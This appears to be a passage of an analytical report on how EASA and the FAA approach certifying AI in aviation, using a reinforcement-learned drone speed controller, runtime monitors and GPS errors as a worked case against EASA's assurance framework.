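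EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that once the system enters service, operators would have to track measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records. Suppose simulations predict one approach within 150 m for every 100 flight hours, and a fleet flies 1,000 hours a day. The operator should then see about ten such approaches a day. If the underlying rate has not changed, it would see 20 or more on only about 0.3% of days, so it could notice a serious deterioration long before enough collisions had occurred to measure their rate. But if the operator calculates the distances from GPS broadcasts, false positions could hide some of these approaches.

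EASA would not let a safety-related system keep learning during flight. Developers would retrain it on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

### A rule proposal and a guidance paper

These ideas appear in two EASA documents with different scope and legal weight. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is a step towards formal requirements, while Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 is guidance on what EASA may expect later.

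| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Highest level of AI | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Learning methods | Supervised and unsupervised | Also reinforcement learning |
| Other techniques | Left for later | Symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge |
| Legal weight | Proposed specifications | Non-binding guidance |
| Comments closed | March 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

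In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with correct answers, such as images labelled "runway" or "no runway". In unsupervised learning, it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA's announcement of the Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, left reinforcement learning to a future extension. The omission follows from the rulemaking task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which based the NPA on the agency's 2024 guidance. That guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2, and its worked examples included a camera-based landing aid and an automatic taxiing system.

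The NPA also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn in service, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article from the drone-training site 120magl. EASA told Halldale that it had deliberately limited how critical an AI system could be at first. A learned separation policy would therefore fall outside the NPA because of its training method and its level of authority. It might also be excluded if a collision could kill people on the ground.

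The consultation has not yet produced a final rule. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA still had to respond to the comments on the NPA. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but had not published it by then.

EASA (2026) described Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, with a consolidation phase to follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detect-and-avoid and conflict management in U-space, Europe's system of drone traffic services, among the possible applications of AI.

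### Learning assurance for a policy trained in simulation

Engineers can inspect a supervised network's training data before training starts, but a reinforcement-learning policy produces most of its own data by acting in a simulator. The same general EASA aims therefore have different practical consequences for the two methods.

For a flight controller trained in simulation, the simulator largely replaces the dataset. EASA expects training, validation and test data to be independent of each other and to represent real operating conditions. Testing on more runs of the training simulator would not meet this expectation, because those runs would contain the same errors as the training data. An independent test would need recorded flights, or at least a simulator with a different sensor model.

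A policy can earn a higher total reward while allowing more close approaches. The developer therefore has to measure separation directly and explain why the chosen penalties produce acceptable behaviour.

As a policy that learns by exploration improves, it gets into fewer dangerous situations and so collects fewer examples of them, a problem that an ordinary dataset does not have. If one step in 20 involves a serious conflict early in training but only one in 2,000 does near the end, a million steps yield 50,000 examples at the early rate and 500 at the later one. A developer should record which conflicts the policy encountered and when, and may need to keep generating rare ones deliberately so that the policy does not lose the ability to handle them.

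Under partial observability, "representative" data would also have to cover different patterns of lost messages, since these can vary between encounters with identical traffic. If a single neighbour sends one message a second, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of received and lost messages over 20 seconds, and a policy with memory may respond differently to each. Testing every pattern for several neighbours would be impossible, so the developer would have to justify a selection that includes long gaps as well as scattered losses. Robustness tests with false positions should likewise vary both the size of the error and how long it lasts.

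Researchers have begun to build safety arguments specifically for reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, into an iterative process for reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. The same structure could be useful for drones, although many of them cannot stop as easily as a ground vehicle can.

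### The American position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. A developer can test a fixed version before release, much like other software, but a system that keeps learning could become unsafe after passing those tests, so it would need safety checks throughout its use.

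The separation policies described so far are learned systems because their trained parameters do not change in flight. This includes recurrent policies, because the rule that updates their memory is also fixed, but testing them requires sequences of observations rather than isolated situations.

The roadmap sets out principles and is not a regulation. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) still cited its first version in October. *Does EASA's AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response*, a commentary by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says that the FAA avoids prescribing assurance methods or committing to dates for binding rules. It also says that EASA tends to regulate before a technology enters service, while the FAA prefers to learn from early use in low-risk settings.

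However, early use provides little evidence about rare faults. A million ten-minute drone deliveries amount to about 167,000 flight hours. Even with no collisions, that record would only support an upper bound of about one collision per 56,000 hours.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a still-pending rule for flying drones beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. FAA-approved service providers would help operators plan flights that do not conflict. Such planning could reduce how many encounters a learned policy has to handle, but it would not correct a false position after take-off.

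Industry bodies have a large role because the FAA relies on accepted standards, and two of their standards are especially relevant to learned control. The first, ARP6983/ED-324, is a joint project of the American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, and is meant to give developers a process for building and certifying machine-learning systems. It was still in preparation when EASA published its 2024 guidance, and EASA still listed the joint committee as a partner while the NPA was open for comment.

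ASTM F3269, the standard for runtime assurance, is further along, having been published in 2017 and revised in 2021. A developer could use it to design safeguards for a learned policy, but would still have to show that the monitor's sensors and the backup manoeuvre work over a city.

### A learned speed controller, item by item

Zongo and colleagues trained a policy that controls a delivery drone's speed using broadcast positions, and it is a useful test case. The table compares the published evidence for this kind of controller with the main items in EASA's framework. The last column assumes a separate monitor with a backup manoeuvre.

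| Item | Published evidence | What is missing | What a monitor could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Two simulated routes, about 65 drones and position errors of up to 60 m | Limits for lost or late messages, wind and other operators' software | Manual checks of limits that sensors can measure |
| Safety assessment | Counts of approaches within 100 m | Consequences of each failure for people on the ground | Part of the policy's responsibility for safety |
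| Simulator and scenarios | A published simulator with drones modelled on a real type | Comparison of traffic and GPS errors with recorded flights | Nothing, because the monitor needs realistic tests too |
| Reward | Published penalties for closeness and speed changes | Evidence that the penalties lead to acceptable collision risk | Reliance on the reward to enforce minimum separation |
| Performance on new cases | Tests of new routes for other policies, and of false positions for this one | Tests of new routes and false positions together | Some of the evidence, if the backup works on every route |
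| Robustness | Results at many levels of false GPS | Errors that last, combined with lost and late messages | Much of it, but only with an independent source of positions |
| Explainability | Known inputs and only three commands | Explanations of individual decisions, tested with users | An explanation of why the monitor intervened |
| Human oversight | A trial with one person watching one simulated drone with a different policy | Trials with one person and many drones | Constant human attention, through delegated oversight |
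| Monitoring in service | None for this policy | Independent measurements of close approaches | Nothing, though its interventions would be a useful indicator |

Security should be a separate item. The experiments included false GPS positions but no broadcasts from nonexistent drones. An attacker who faked such a broadcast could make real drones brake, and a monitor that relies on the same broadcasts would probably make them brake harder. A radar or camera with a clear view could show that the reported drone isn't there.

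A monitor looks like the most promising way to fill several gaps at once. Engineers could write it as conventional software and verify it under DO-178C, so the safety argument would rely less on the learned policy. How much less depends on what the monitor can detect, which is a difficulty on the crossing routes.

Suppose two drones approach the crossing at right angles, each at 20 m/s and the same distance from it, so that they collide if neither reacts. The monitor in one drone can slow it by 2.57 m/s each second, down to the simulated minimum of 7.5 m/s, while the other holds its speed. To keep the two at least 100 m apart, the monitor has to start braking when they are about 300 m apart. If it starts at 200 m, they pass within about 60 m of each other.

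When the drones are 300 m apart, each is still about 210 m from the crossing. A tall building on the corner would hide them from each other's cameras and radar, so an independent onboard sensor might detect the conflict too late. The monitor would then have to rely again on broadcasts, which have the same GPS errors that affect the policy. A ground radar or camera at the crossing could fill the gap, but its coverage, delay and radio link would become part of the safety case. Changing height would also give the monitor more options, if the airspace above and below is free.

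Despite these difficulties, regulators could still approve less demanding operations. An operator could begin by flying drones over an industrial area, with a large minimum separation and a monitor that ends the flight when position quality falls. The developer could then make a safety case for a much smaller operating domain. The results would be a poor guide to how the learned policy performs in dense traffic over a city centre, where it is supposed to be most useful.

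### Objections from pilots and engineers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, fears that EASA will give AI too much authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track its inputs and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system. EASA agrees that AI must not lower the level of safety, but its work on Level 3 shows that it does not accept a permanent ban on automated decisions.

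The pilots' position, if applied strictly, would rule out a separation policy that sends commands to dozens of drones every second. Their concern about opaque decisions is harder to dismiss, since a supervisor who cannot tell whether a drone is slowing because of real traffic or a GPS error has little basis for overriding it.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. This lets developers use new methods, but it also leaves them unsure how much evidence will be enough. For example, two companies could test the same policy against "representative" GPS errors and reach very different conclusions, because one used independent errors every second and the other used errors that last for a whole street. Werner proposes starting from a description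 of how the system will operate and deriving the conditions for the learned component step by step.

The pace of approval is also disputed. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or of Level 3B systems before 2050. EASA's 2026 announcement of Issue 03 gives no such dates. If Mitchell is right, air taxis and drones will have to rely for years on conventional separation or on learned systems that only advise a person.

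In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that regulators must define what authority a machine has as well as certify how well it works. However much testing it passes, a controller that reliably changes speed might still have no clear permission to delay a medical delivery so that another operator's drone can pass. When drones running different companies' policies meet at a crossing, someone has to decide which drone gives way and who is responsible if neither does.
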